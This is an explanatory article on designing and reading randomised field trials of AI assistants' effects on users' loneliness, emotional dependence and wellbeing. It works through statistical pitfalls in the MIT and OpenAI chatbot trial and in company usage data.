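# Designing field trials of how AI assistants affect users' wellbeing and social lives

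## What a field trial of an AI assistant measures

A field trial of an AI assistant is a randomised experiment on people in their everyday surroundings. Some participants use a general-purpose chat program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and others do something else. Researchers record psychosocial outcomes in both groups, such as loneliness, mood, time spent with friends and dependence on the AI itself. The large trials date from 2025 and 2026 and were prompted by a change in how people use AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, conducted before the paper's own trial. A third of them said they had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous twelve months, mostly through general-purpose assistants.

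Comparing users of an AI assistant with non-users doesn't show whether using one changes a person's social life and wellbeing.

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison among 20,847 people in spring 2025. Of those who used AI at least daily, 32.0% had symptoms of at least moderate depression, against 25.9% of everyone else. But the daily users were also more often men, more often graduates and nearly twice as likely to have a household income above $100,000, and only 7% of them were 65 or older, against 22% of the rest. After statistical adjustment for these traits, daily users still had about 30% higher odds of depression.

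Adjustment can only account for what the researchers measured. Depression may come before the AI use, as when someone who already feels low and sleeps badly turns to a chatbot at night. Or losing a job may cause both low mood and long evenings spent rewriting a CV with an assistant. Perlis and colleagues say their data are consistent with AI use causing symptoms, symptoms causing AI use, or neither.

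### An invented trial

The standard remedy is to choose at random who uses the assistant. Suppose researchers recruit 400 adults who have never used one. They give free accounts to 200 of them, chosen at random, and the other 200 wait eight weeks for theirs. Then everyone fills in a loneliness questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. The account group averages 42 and the waiting group 43.

A computer assigns people to the two groups at random. This spreads lost jobs, bad marriages and past depression about evenly between the groups, along with all the things nobody thought to ask about. Nobody can observe how the same 200 people would have fared without the account, so the trial uses the waiting group to estimate it.

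The comparator is what the waiting group does instead of using the assistant, which here is eight more weeks of life as before. A different comparator changes the meaning of the result. If those 200 people had kept a diary every evening, the one-point gap would show how the assistant compares with a diary.

Now suppose that 120 people in the account group use the assistant regularly and 80 never open it. Adherence means how far participants do what their group is supposed to do, and here it is 60%. Dropping the 80 from the analysis would skew the comparison. Suppose they have busy social lives and average 39 on the questionnaire, while the 120 users average 44, which gives the whole group's average of 42. The waiting group, which averages 43, still includes its own busy people who would have ignored an account, and nobody can identify them. If only the 120 users were compared with the waiting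 group, the assistant would seem to make people a point lonelier, although the full account group averages a point lower than the waiting group.

The intention-to-treat effect avoids this problem by comparing the groups as the computer assigned them, whether or not people adhered. Here it is 42 minus 43, a one-point reduction in loneliness. Researchers have to keep measuring people who have stopped using the assistant, as ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline shared by drug regulators, explains. The 80 people who never logged in dilute the result, which describes the effect of receiving an account. Estimating the complier effect, the effect among people whose behaviour the assignment changed, requires further assumptions.

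Dose is the amount or intensity of exposure, such as minutes of chat a week. In the invented trial, one person might chat for five minutes a week and another for two hours, and a researcher might want to know whether the second is worse off. Even in a randomised trial, comparing heavy with light users has the same problem as the Perlis survey, because the two groups differ in more than how much they chat. Accounts were assigned at random, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk longer.

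Whether one point is a lot depends on how widely people's scores vary. The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation, or SD. If the SD is 10 points, a one-point gap is 0.1 SD, enough to move a person from the middle of the loneliness ranking to about 46th place in a hundred. Researchers can compare effects in SDs across questionnaires of different lengths, but Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues (2025), in *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, caution that they should state which group's SD they used. If a trial recruits only lonely people, the SD might shrink to 5, and the same one-point gap would be 0.2 SD.

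Randomisation guarantees a fair comparison only at the moment of assignment. If 10 people later drop out of the account group and 40 out of the waiting group, perhaps because waiting annoyed them, this differential attrition may mean the remaining groups no longer match. The trial also cannot use a placebo, because participants know whether they have been using an assistant for eight weeks. They may guess what the researchers expect and shade their answers to suit. This demand effect matters a good deal when nearly every outcome is measured by questionnaire.

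### The outcomes

Most trials measure loneliness with some version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales* describes the full version as having 20 questions, such as "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?", with answers from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Russell (1996), in *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)*, found that scores a year apart correlated at 0.73, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. So the scale measures something fairly stable about a person. This makes it reliable, but a few weeks may be too short for scores to change much, whatever the assistant does.

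Shorter versions are common. A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used eight questions and gave results on a scale from 1 to 4. Participants began at an average of 2.22 with an SD of 0.77, so an effect of 0.1 SD would be less than a tenth of a point. A three-question version made for telephone surveys gives totals from 3 to 9, as *Increased prevalence of loneliness and associated risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic* explains. With so few possible scores, it will miss small changes in any one person.

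Time spent with other people is separate from loneliness, since a person can spend every evening in company and feel alone, or see almost nobody and be content. Fang and colleagues measured both for this reason, using the six-question Lubben Social Network Scale for contact with friends, family and the wider community. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, also list a Lubben scale, but they label the outcome "social support" where Fang and colleagues call it "socialization", so it is worth checking which questionnaire a label refers to. Zhao and colleagues also sent participants short daily surveys on how many people they had dealt with and how long they had spent socialising. The answers are still self-reported, but they are closer to a record of behaviour than a general impression at the end of the month.

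To measure emotional dependence on the AI, Fang and colleagues adapted questions about craving from a scale of dependence on other people. The reworded questions cover distress at being apart from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. The study used the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale to measure problematic use, which is excessive, compulsive use that damages other parts of life. Long hours alone don't make use problematic. A translator may work with an assistant all day without a problem, and even someone who uses one for half an hour in total may be unable to stop checking it at dinner.

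Both of these outcomes make little sense for people who don't use an assistant. Fang and colleagues took their baseline measurements of dependence and problematic use after the first week of chatting, so the baseline already includes any change during that week. In the invented trial, the waiting group would have no sensible way to answer questions about either outcome.

General wellbeing is the broadest and vaguest outcome. In its guidelines for statistical agencies, the OECD (2025) divides it into how people judge their lives on reflection, what feelings they have, and whether their lives seem worthwhile and purposeful. An assistant could plausibly affect these in different directions. For example, it might make people dread their tax returns less but also find their jobs less meaningful.

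Trials should measure momentary mood separately from these outcomes. Fang and colleagues had participants rate their emotional state before and after each day's chat, and complete the loneliness and dependence scales weekly. A pleasant conversation may improve someone's mood for twenty minutes without changing the rest of their week. Chats may also replace phone calls to a sister, so that each chat feels good but the person ends the year with less company. Averaging the ratings after each chat would make that look like a benefit.

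Kirk and colleagues build on a related distinction from the psychology of addiction, between "liking" (the pleasure an experience gives) and "wanting" (the urge to have it again). The two usually go together, but people can keep seeking out something they enjoy less and less. A single rating of how nice the chat was can't show this, so Kirk and colleagues took measurements daily, weekly and monthly.

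### Four effects under one name

"The effect of AI assistants" can refer to several different quantities, depending on the people studied, the comparison, the outcome, and when it is measured. Statisticians call the exact quantity a trial sets out to estimate the estimand.

Small design choices can change what a trial measures. Heinrich and colleagues describe two imaginary trials of the same online programme for depression, with the same kind of patients, the same waiting list and the same questionnaire at eight weeks. One trial measures only the people still using the programme and fills in the missing scores as if the others had carried on, so it estimates the programme's effect if nobody quit. The other measures everybody, so it estimates the effect of giving people access, whether or not they quit. Heinrich and colleagues regard the effect of access as the more natural target because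 users of online programmes mostly decide for themselves how much to use them, and the same reasoning seems to hold for assistants.

The larger differences come from what researchers change in people's lives.

| Effect of | Participants | Comparator | What researchers randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting to use an assistant | People without one | Carrying on without | Who gets an account |
| Stopping | Established users | Carrying on as usual | Who gives it up for a time |
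| Using it more | Users | Their usual amount | Encouragement or limits on use |
| Using a warmer one | Users | A more reserved assistant | The assistant's manner |

Zhao and colleagues argue that experiments which introduce people to AI can show effects only for new adopters, and that learning about established users requires taking the assistant away. The effects of stopping may not be the reverse of the effects of starting. Suppose someone took up an assistant two years ago and gradually stopped asking a colleague for help. If she lost the assistant, she might go back to the colleague, or she might be stuck because the colleague has since changed jobs. Researchers could learn little from either outcome about a newcomer's first month. Zhao and colleagues also point out that trials of starting get harder to run as non-users become scarce. The people left to recruit will increasingly be those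 who have had every chance to use an assistant and declined, and an effect on them may not carry over to anyone else.

Researchers can cap how many minutes people spend with an AI assistant or send reminders to use it, but they can't easily control what people use the added minutes for or which uses they cut. This makes the amount of use hard to randomise cleanly, because half an hour of help with a spreadsheet is a different treatment from half an hour talking about a break-up.

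Kirk and colleagues varied another kind of dose, the AI's warmth. They changed how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment. Such a trial can cleanly isolate one feature of an assistant, but everyone in it talks to an AI. If warm and cold versions increased loneliness equally, the difference between the groups would be zero, and a careless reader might conclude that assistants are harmless.

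### Everyday conditions and controlled ones

Which of these effects matters depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A person deciding whether to give up the assistant needs a different trial from a company deciding how friendly to make it. In 1967 the French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch drew a distinction along these lines, which Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009) summarise in *Making trials matter*. An explanatory trial tests a causal claim under controlled conditions, to find out whether a treatment can work. A pragmatic trial tests whether it does work in normal practice. The choice also affects what the comparison group does. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* retells the statisticians' example of a drug that patients take for 30 days to make radiotherapy more effective. In the explanatory version, the comparison group also waits 30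 days before radiotherapy, so that only the drug differs. In the pragmatic version, that group starts radiotherapy at once, as in a real hospital, so the trial tests whether the drug's benefit outweighs the delay. An explanatory trial of an assistant would fix the model, the topic and the minutes of use, and a pragmatic one would give people an account and let them use it as they liked. Treweek and Zwarenstein stress that trials lie on a continuum between the two, which the later rating tool PRECIS-2 breaks down into scores.

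Many of the trials of assistants so far sit well towards the explanatory end, and three limits follow.

The most basic is forced exposure, in which people chat because the study requires it or pays for it. Ordinarily, people choose when, how much and for what to use an assistant, according to need and habit. Some will use it heavily in a bad week and forget about it in a good one. A daily quota reduces that variation. In the invented trial, it would also require the 80 people who never opened their accounts to use the assistant, so the average would include the effect of making uninterested people chat. It isn't clear in advance whether this would make the harms of assistants look larger, because reluctant participants might resent the chore, or smaller, because the heaviest users might never reach the amount that would hurt them.

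A trial's length also limits what it can measure. Four weeks may be long enough for the novelty to wear off, but friendships tend to weaken over months and years as people stop calling each other. A null result at four weeks is therefore weak evidence about the first year. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their 28-day trial may miss longer-term effects and changes in how people use the chatbot.

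Fang and colleagues gave some participants a new personal topic each day, such as "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life", and gave others impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Researchers like set topics because they make groups comparable. But thinking about gratitude every day might change how people feel with or without a chatbot. To separate the effect of the topics from that of the chatbot, a trial would need another group writing on the same topics in a notebook.

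## The MIT and OpenAI trial: 28 days of assigned chatting

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI did not randomise the comparisons that journalists have cited from their trial as evidence that ChatGPT makes people lonelier, or those that critics of that reading have cited as evidence that chatbots help.

Fang and colleagues paid participants $100 to chat with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use typed text, a neutral voice, or an "engaging" voice with a livelier and more emotional manner. They also randomly assigned each person to receive a personal topic each day, receive an impersonal one, or talk about whatever they liked. This made nine groups, with about 109 people in each among the 981 who finished.

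Because all nine groups chatted, the trial can compare voice with text and personal topics with impersonal ones, but not chatting with not chatting. This limits what can be concluded from one of its most quoted results, that participants were on average less lonely at the end than at the start. The chatbot may have helped, but the weather may also have improved, people may answer a loneliness questionnaire differently the fifth time they see it, and those whose month went badly may have been more likely to quit. Most of these influences would also have affected a group without a chatbot. Fortune (2026) describes a later 28-day trial of 12,365 people that included such a group.

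Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, but only 981 (39%) finished. An intention-to-treat analysis would also need final questionnaires from the other 1,558. If people who found text dull left the text groups, while people who found the engaging voice creepy left the voice groups, the finishers would differ systematically between modes. Even if every group lost the same kind of people, the results would describe only those willing to complete a month of daily chats for $100.

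### Five minutes a day

Participants who finished the trial used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, or about two and a half hours in total. Individual averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes a day, so some people fell well short of the requirement and a few far exceeded it.

The five-minute requirement makes these minutes hard to interpret. Participants who average five minutes may be stopping as soon as they meet it, and those who average two may be skipping part of the task. Only someone who averages fifteen has clearly chosen to keep talking. The first five minutes are forced exposure, and any time beyond that is somewhat closer to ordinary use, although the study may still have set the topic and the mode.

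The quota also limits what the trial can show about heavy use. Even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day, so the trial provides almost no information about people who talk to an assistant for two hours every evening.

### Measuring dependence too late

The late baseline causes a further problem for emotional dependence and problematic use, because Fang and colleagues adjusted the final scores for the scores from the end of the first week.

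Suppose everyone begins with a dependence score of 1.2. During the first week, the engaging voice raises it to 1.6 and text raises it to 1.3, and after that nothing changes. The voice has then made its users 0.3 points more dependent than text has. An analysis that compares people with the same score at the end of week one would find no difference between voice and text, because all the change had happened by then. Comparing the final scores without that adjustment would show the 0.3-point difference.

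This matters because dependence may have built up faster in the first week, when novelty is greatest and people form habits around a new daily task. A null result on these two outcomes is therefore weaker evidence than a null result on loneliness, which the researchers measured before anyone had chatted.

### Two versions of the results

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, after adjusting for minutes of use. The advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended conversation.

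*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which the team revised in October, found no significant effect of any assigned condition, although the conversations differed between conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more or felt more drawn to it socially tended to report more dependence and problematic use.

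Both versions analyse the same 981 people and the same roughly 300,000 messages. The March conclusions are still repeated despite the revision. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a parallel study that also examines ChatGPT logs, repeats the voice benefit in its summary, with the condition "when controlling for usage duration", and a later article by 404 Media still relays the March findings. It is therefore worth checking which version a claim about this trial comes from.

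The October result is the better guide to the effects of voice because it compares the randomly assigned groups. The March version already contained much the same result. One of its analyses used a mixed model, a regression that accounts for repeated answers from the same person, and found no significant effect of mode. The apparent benefit of voice came from other regressions that included minutes of use.

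### Why adjusting for minutes misleads

People with the engaging voice chatted for 6.16 minutes a day on average, people with the neutral voice for 5.56, and people who typed for 4.35. Adjusting for this difference is meant to make the comparison fairer by estimating how voice and text would compare if everyone had chatted for the same time.

The assigned mode changed how long people chatted. Age and starting loneliness are safe to adjust for because they exist before assignment, so the assignment can't affect them. Adjusting for minutes of use means comparing people who chatted for the same time in different modes, and these people may not be alike.

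A regression that adjusts for minutes of use can show a benefit from voice that doesn't exist. Suppose the mode has no effect on loneliness, and the text and engaging-voice groups both average 42 on the questionnaire, which is scored from 20 to 80. Suppose also that lonelier people talk longer, so that within each group every extra daily minute goes with half a point more loneliness. For someone who chats for 6.16 minutes a day, the expected score is 42 in the voice group, where that is the average, and 42.9 in the text group, where it is 1.81 minutes above average. At equal minutes, the voice user therefore looks 0.9 points less lonely.

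A contented person can easily chat with a friendly voice assistant for more than six minutes while cooking dinner, but someone who types for six minutes probably has more on their mind.

Even if lonely people didn't chat longer, few people would need the adjusted estimate. If an engaging voice made people lonelier by keeping them online, adjusting for minutes would remove that harm from the estimate. A person deciding whether to switch on voice mode gets the extra minutes along with the voice. Minutes of speech and typing also aren't equivalent doses, since most people talk much faster than they type.

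In the real trial, the false benefit would probably be tiny. In the March version, people whose use was one SD higher scored 0.034 points higher on the four-point loneliness scale. The gap between text and engaging voice was 1.81 minutes, which is probably no more than one SD of use, given the wide range. If so, adjusting for minutes in a simple regression would make engaging voice look better than text by at most about 0.03 points, and a correct analysis of 981 people shouldn't find that difference significant.

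The March regression, however, seems to have counted each person's five weekly questionnaires as coming from five separate people. Its table lists 4,896 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities estimated. With one observation per person, the figure should be about 970. The listed figure instead fits a dataset of 4,905 rows, which is five questionnaires for each of 981 people.

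Five answers from one person carry much less information than answers from five different people. If each person's five rows were exact copies, treating them as independent would make the standard error, which measures how far chance typically throws off an estimate, too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A rough calculation from the trial's figures, assuming groups of equal size, gives a correct standard error of about 0.03 points for a difference in loneliness between two modes. A gap of 0.03 points would then be unremarkable, but it would pass the usual test for significance if the standard error were wrongly estimated as 0.013. The trial could therefore have produced such a result without any benefit of voice, though this doesn't prove that the voice benefit arose in this way, since the March regressions also let the effect of voice vary with use.

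By the same calculation, with about 327 people in each mode, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD in loneliness. The October null result therefore means that voice and text probably don't differ much in their effect on finishers' loneliness over four weeks at five minutes a day. The evidence is weaker for any single combination, such as an engaging voice with personal topics, because a comparison between two groups of 109 would need a difference of nearly 0.2 SD for the same chance of detection.

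### Why heavier users might end up lonelier

The finding that remained after the revision is that people who used the chatbot more did worse. But participants chose any use beyond the assigned minimum, so comparing heavy with light users has the same weakness as the survey by Perlis and colleagues, although the trial has better records of use.

Some people probably talked to the chatbot longer because they were already lonely before the trial. Others had more free evenings, which would give them both more time to chat and lower scores for contact with friends. Somebody whose partner moved out in week two may have become lonelier and then turned to the chatbot.

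Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's loneliness at the start, which deals with part of the first problem. It would deal with all of it if the questionnaire measured loneliness perfectly, but people misread questions, and their answers vary with their mood that day. Suppose heavy users average 45 on the 20-to-80 scale and light users 39, and take one person from each group who scores 42 at the start. That score is low for a heavy user, so it probably understates their usual loneliness, and high for a light user, so it probably overstates theirs. If a fifth of any distance from the group's average is due to chance, the heavy user can expect to score 42.6 next time and the light user 41.4, a gap of 1.2 points even though neither person's real loneliness has changed.

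The size of this error is easy to work out for a whole trial. Let true loneliness stay constant, so that the chatbot has no effect, and let it correlate 0.3 with minutes of use. Let the questionnaire have a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. The noise weakens the correlation between use and measured loneliness to 0.3 × √0.8, or 0.268, both at the start and at the end. The two loneliness scores correlate 0.8 with each other. Regressing final loneliness on use and starting loneliness then gives this coefficient for use:

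(0.268 − 0.8 × 0.268) / (1 − 0.268²) = 0.058

So in a trial with no effect, a person one SD higher in use would still seem to end up about 0.06 SD lonelier, even after adjustment for starting loneliness. A larger sample would only make this false result more precise.

To compare this with the trial, we need to express the trial's result in the same units. The published coefficient is 0.034 points on the four-point loneliness scale per SD of minutes of use. The SD of loneliness was 0.77 points, so the association is 0.044 SD, which is smaller than the error in the example.

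The example's assumptions may be too pessimistic. In the March regression, each extra point of starting loneliness was associated with 0.877 more points of final loneliness, so the scores may have been more reliable than 0.8. With a reliability of 0.88, the error falls to 0.037 SD, which would still account for most of the published association. The correlation between true loneliness and use matters more. If it were only 0.1, the error would be about 0.02 SD at a reliability of 0.8 and about 0.01 SD at 0.88, and most of the association would need another explanation. That could be harm from the chatbot or an event during the trial, such as the partner moving out in week two, that a questionnaire at the start could not measure.

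Some of the variation in minutes of use was random because it came from the assigned mode. The engaging voice added 1.81 minutes a day compared with text, and October's analysis found no significant harm. However, the increase is too small to show whether extra minutes are harmless. Even if 1.81 minutes were a full SD of use and the whole published association were causal, the voice group would end up only 0.044 SD lonelier, less than half the difference the trial could reliably detect. The voice might also have effects of its own that cancel out those of the extra minutes. To measure the effect of dose, a trial has to assign it directly and make the groups differ much more, as the later trial of AI warmth by Kirk and colleagues did with a different kind of dose.

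### Would change scores help?

In May 2025, when only the March version existed, critics raised the possibility of reverse causation: people who were already distressed may have used the chatbot more, so the trial could not support a claim that longer use causes harm. This objection is fair, and it applies equally to the October version.

Their proposed remedy is less convincing. They wanted the researchers to analyse the change in each person's score instead of the final score adjusted for the starting score. They imagined a heavy user whose score improves from 32, the highest possible total on the eight loneliness questions, to 22. They argued that the regression would link his heavy use to high loneliness despite his improvement, because 22 is still higher than most people's score.

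But adjusting for the starting score means comparing him with other people who started at 32. The average starting total was about 18. If that average stayed the same and the published coefficient of 0.877 held, someone who began at 32 would be expected to finish at about 30. He finishes eight points below that, so his heavy use would count as evidence in the chatbot's favour.

If researchers analyse the change and also adjust for the starting score, they get exactly the same coefficient for use as before. The results differ only if they leave out the starting score, which assumes that, if the chatbot had no effect, a person who starts ten points above somebody else would on average finish ten points above them too. Usually the gap shrinks, because people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average next time (regression to the mean). A man who joins the trial during the worst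 week of his year will probably feel better a month later, whatever he does in between. If people in a bad week also chat more, researchers who analyse the change without adjusting for the starting score will credit the chatbot with their recovery.

Change scores work better in some cases, however. In the worked example above, use depended on long-standing loneliness, not on chance variation in the score on the day of the questionnaire. A change score would then correctly show no effect, while adjusting for the starting score gives the false 0.06. But suppose that use correlates 0.3 with actual loneliness at the start, including any temporary increase, and that loneliness at the start and end again correlates 0.8. Adjustment would then correctly show no effect, while a change score would show a false one.

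| What leads people to chat more | Final score, adjusted for starting score | Change score |
|---|---|---|
| Long-standing loneliness | 0.06 SD lonelier | No effect |
| Loneliness at the start, bad patches included | No effect | 0.06 SD less lonely |

In both rows the true effect is zero, and the figures show the apparent effect of one SD more use. Real people probably chat more for both reasons. If these were the only two processes, the true effect would lie between the two estimates, so it would be useful to report both. Neither method could correct for loneliness that rises during the trial and then leads people to chat more.

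### What the critics kept

The critics also doubted that the association with use reflected harm, because the average participant chatted for only about five minutes a day, which seemed to them too little to make anyone lonelier or emotionally dependent. That doubt is reasonable, but they also argued that the trial's main message should be that participants became less lonely, especially with an engaging voice, because people benefit from expressing their feelings and being heard. If five minutes a day is too little to harm people, it is hard to see why it should be enough to help them. The trial also had no comparison group for the general fall in loneliness, and the special benefit of the engaging voice no longer appeared in the October revision.

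The critics also objected to the comparator. The March regressions compared the personal and impersonal topics with open-ended conversation, in which people could talk about anything. The critics would have preferred the impersonal topics as a kind of placebo, since open-ended chats may turn personal. That makes sense for finding out whether talking about oneself to a chatbot has effects that chatting about history doesn't. The open-ended groups are more useful for learning about everyday life, because they are the closest this trial comes to ordinary use. The difference between personal and impersonal topics can still be calculated from the same regression. Neither comparison shows what would have happened to people with no chatbot.

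The critics were right that the effects are small, but they read one coefficient, 0.05 for contact with other people, as a correlation of about 0.05. Like the loneliness coefficient, it can't be read directly as a correlation, because use was in standard deviations and the outcome was in points on its own scale.

They also warned that their objections don't show chatbots are safe. They noted that the trial was short, that five minutes a day may be too little to do harm, and that people already in serious distress may react differently from others. A small average effect doesn't rule out harm to that last group. Suppose one user in a hundred became a full SD lonelier because of the chatbot and everyone else stayed the same. Average loneliness would rise by 0.01 SD, far too little for this trial to detect. About ten of the 981 finishers would be affected, roughly one in each of the nine groups,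 and anyone who quit because they felt worse would be missing from the results.

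## What ordinary use looks like in company data

Alongside its trial with MIT, OpenAI studied customers who were using ChatGPT for their own reasons. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations and surveyed about 4,000 people. According to The New York Times, the company had never studied its users' emotional attachment before.

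### Classifying conversations without reading them

Only a language model read the conversations. It answered a fixed list of questions about each one, starting with five broad ones, such as whether the user sounded lonely or seemed to depend on the chatbot for emotional support. If it answered yes to a broad question, it then answered more specific ones, such as whether the assistant called the user "honey". OpenAI stored the answers under an internal user number and kept none of the text for the study. This protects privacy but prevents anyone from checking a surprising result against what the user wrote.

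Everyone in the study used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud in real time, so they weren't typical ChatGPT users. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day joined the heavy-user group and stayed in it. The detailed analysis covers only the roughly 6,000 heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English.

Even among these people, emotional use was concentrated. For most of the questions, the answer was yes in fewer than 1% of most heavy users' conversations. The top tenth had yes answers regularly, and a few people had them in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues ranked users separately for each question, so the top tenth for pet names may not be the same people as the top tenth for seeking comfort.

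They also followed heavy users for up to three months. Emotional content stayed flat or fell for most of them and rose for a small number. But each person entered the heavy-user group on a day of exceptionally high use, so regression to the mean could explain some of the falls.

In the survey, 1,743 heavy users and 2,333 randomly chosen voice users answered 11 questions in a pop-up. The two groups gave similar answers, and only a minority in each considered ChatGPT a friend. Those who did also had more emotional conversations according to the classifiers, although this comparison is based on only about 400 people. The pop-up appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey missed people who talked to ChatGPT on their phones and never opened the site.

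### What people use assistants for

Broader samples show mostly practical use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025. Nearly 80% of them were for practical guidance, looking up information or writing. Messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total, and *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (Axios, 2026) reports that the shift away from work continued through December 2025.

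Estimates of emotional use vary with what researchers count. The first figure in the table comes from a summary of the Chatterji study by the United Nations University (UNU). The other two come from Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) and *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026).

| Assistant and date | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
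| ChatGPT, to July 2025 | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages |
| Claude, 2025 | Interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and roleplay | 2.9% of conversations |
| Claude, March and April 2026 | Asking what to do in one's own life | About 6% of conversations |

The two Claude figures don't show that emotional use doubled in a year, because the 2026 definition includes questions about health and careers, which make up more than half of the 6%. Relationships make up 12% of the 6%, or about 0.7% of all conversations. In the 2025 study, companionship and roleplay together came to less than 0.5%, but Anthropic had first removed creative writing and very short roleplay, so someone who wrote a story every night about being loved would not have counted.

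All these figures are shares of messages or conversations, and the share of people who have emotional conversations can be far larger. Suppose a third of users have one emotional conversation in every 20 and the rest have none. Then only 1.7% of all conversations are emotional. The low shares in company data are therefore compatible with the much higher figure in the UK survey by Kirk and colleagues, which counted people.

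*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time, using the full ChatGPT histories of 300 regular users who had been active for almost two years on average. These users increasingly treated ChatGPT as a companion and told it more about themselves. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one of its suggestions for how to continue rose from about 11% to almost 50%. But ChatGPT also changed during those years, and its suggestions became much more prominent after the release of GPT-4o. So the histories can't show how much of the shift came from users growing closer to ChatGPT and how much came from changes to the product.

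### How the trial's topics and minutes compare

Few conversations in the logs are about personal topics like those the MIT and OpenAI trial assigned. The trial's impersonal prompts, such as one about saving money and budgeting, look more like what most people ask. Phang and colleagues found that when participants could choose their own topics, small talk made up a larger share of conversations for those who used ChatGPT more. The average conversation is therefore a poor guide to what the heaviest users do.

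Ordinary users also seem to spend more time with assistants than the trial's average of about five minutes a day. The analytics firm Sensor Tower put average daily use of the ChatGPT app at 16 minutes in the first half of 2025, according to *Gen AI apps doubled their revenue, grew to 1.7B downloads*. Another firm, Apptopia, estimated that 10% of ChatGPT users spent at least 30 minutes a day on it in June 2025. The trial's heaviest user averaged less than that. The comparison is rough because Apptopia averages over people who open the app on a given day, while the trial's averages include days when people skipped the task.

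Estimates for the heaviest users are less certain. Blacker (2026), in *Gen AI Chatbots*, reports that the top tenth of ChatGPT users spent 148 minutes a day on it in June 2025, also from Apptopia's data. At that rate, they alone would add 14.8 minutes to the overall average, leaving hardly any of Sensor Tower's 16 minutes for everyone else, so at least one of the estimates is probably wrong. Some heavy use may also be for work. Blacker interprets three hours a day among Claude's heaviest users as a sign that they have built it into their jobs.

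Use also grows after the first month, so a 28-day trial of new users would miss this growth. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than in their first 28 days and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

### What the logs leave out

A log may show that someone asked at eleven at night how to apologise to a sister, but not whether they rang her or would have rung her sooner without the assistant. In Anthropic's 2026 study, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as friends or professionals. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or "who would they have asked instead".

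Each company also sees only its own product. Fortune, citing Apptopia's data, reports that about one in five AI users uses more than one app, so a person whose ChatGPT use drops may have moved their evening chats to Gemini. Researchers can follow people across apps by recording activity on their devices. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) uses a panel of volunteers who agreed to let a measurement company link their assistant use with their browsing and searches. Its analysis covers timing, message length and broad types of website, but no conversation text, so it can show when people use an assistant but not what they confide in it.

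Logs also provide little evidence about causes. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 ordinary conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most of the emotional signs they looked for were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. But in the trial, which assigned voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. Their explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

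### Harms too rare for a trial to see

Suppose none of the 981 people who finished the trial had suffered a serious harm, such as a psychotic episode. That would be reassuring, but the harm could still be fairly common. If each person independently has a probability *p* of being harmed, the chance that all 981 escape is (1 − *p*)^981. The largest plausible *p* is usually taken as the value that makes this chance 5%:

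1 − 0.05^(1/981) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of people, gives almost the same answer (3/981, or about 0.3%). If the true rate were 0.3%, trials of this size would average about three cases, but about one in 20 would have none. Among 800 million weekly users, 0.3% is 2.4 million people. The calculation covers only participants who finished the trial.

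OpenAI's own estimates are lower than 0.3%. The internet ethicist Irina Raicu quotes its October 2025 figure that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* adds that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, these rates amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively. If 0.07% of people were affected, a trial of 981 would have about an even chance of including no one affected.

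Only surveillance of a very large population can find and count such cases, and even then a small classifier error can distort the count. A classifier that wrongly flags one healthy user in 1,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.1%, which is more than OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. Clinicians would need to check a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, with the users' permission, to estimate how many flagged cases are real and how many cases the classifier misses.

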